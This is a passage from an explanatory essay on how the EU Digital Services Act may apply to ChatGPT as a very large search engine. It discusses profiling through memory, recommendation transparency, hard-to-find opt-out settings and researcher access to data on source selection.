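Google and Bing matter here because both now put AI-written summaries among their search results, as Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) observe in *Between search and platform*. The legal scholar Mast (2026) writes in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* that ChatGPT, a separate app, was the first language model to come under these rules. Mast expects chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they have enough users, but a Commission spokesperson quoted in TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* said that language models would need a "case-by-case"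 decision.

Nobody knows yet how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search function, and that the chat function could count as one. If the chat function doesn't count, the DSA might apply to source weights when they affect a search but not when they affect the wording of the reply.

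Article 38 is also hard to apply to an assistant. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that using memory from past conversations to shape answers should count as profiling. OpenAI might then satisfy Article 38 by letting users turn memory off and use a temporary chat. But even then, the assistant will use a job, an illness or a political leaning that the user reveals in the current conversation. Article 38 doesn't make clear whether an option without profiling would have to ignore those details too.

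The law gives users a choice but doesn't always require an explanation. Online platforms must describe the main factors behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions, but Freshfields, a law firm, notes that this duty doesn't apply to search engines. The law might therefore require ChatGPT to let Tom switch off source weights, but this duty might not require it to tell him how they had affected his answers.

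A required option can also be hard to find. In March 2026, the digital-rights network EDRi submitted a complaint that YouTube had made its option without profiling "counter-intuitive and difficult to access" (EDRi, 2026). The complaint is not a ruling. It relies partly on DSA rules for online platforms on accessible settings and manipulative design, so a similar complaint about a search engine could be harder to win.

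Other parts of the DSA may do more to reveal whether source weights narrow what people read. Very large services must assess their effects on media pluralism, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think these assessments should cover how ChatGPT selects and cites sources. Approved researchers can also request data from these services to study such effects. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Once the duties apply to OpenAI, researchers could request similar data from it and compare which publishers ChatGPT cites when memory is on and when it is off.

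If Tom turned off all memory to stop the assistant from favouring the magazine, he would also lose its record of his stone walls and small radiators, which improves its answers about heating. The DSA sets only a minimum, so a developer can give source trust its own switch and let Tom leave the rest of the assistant's memory on.
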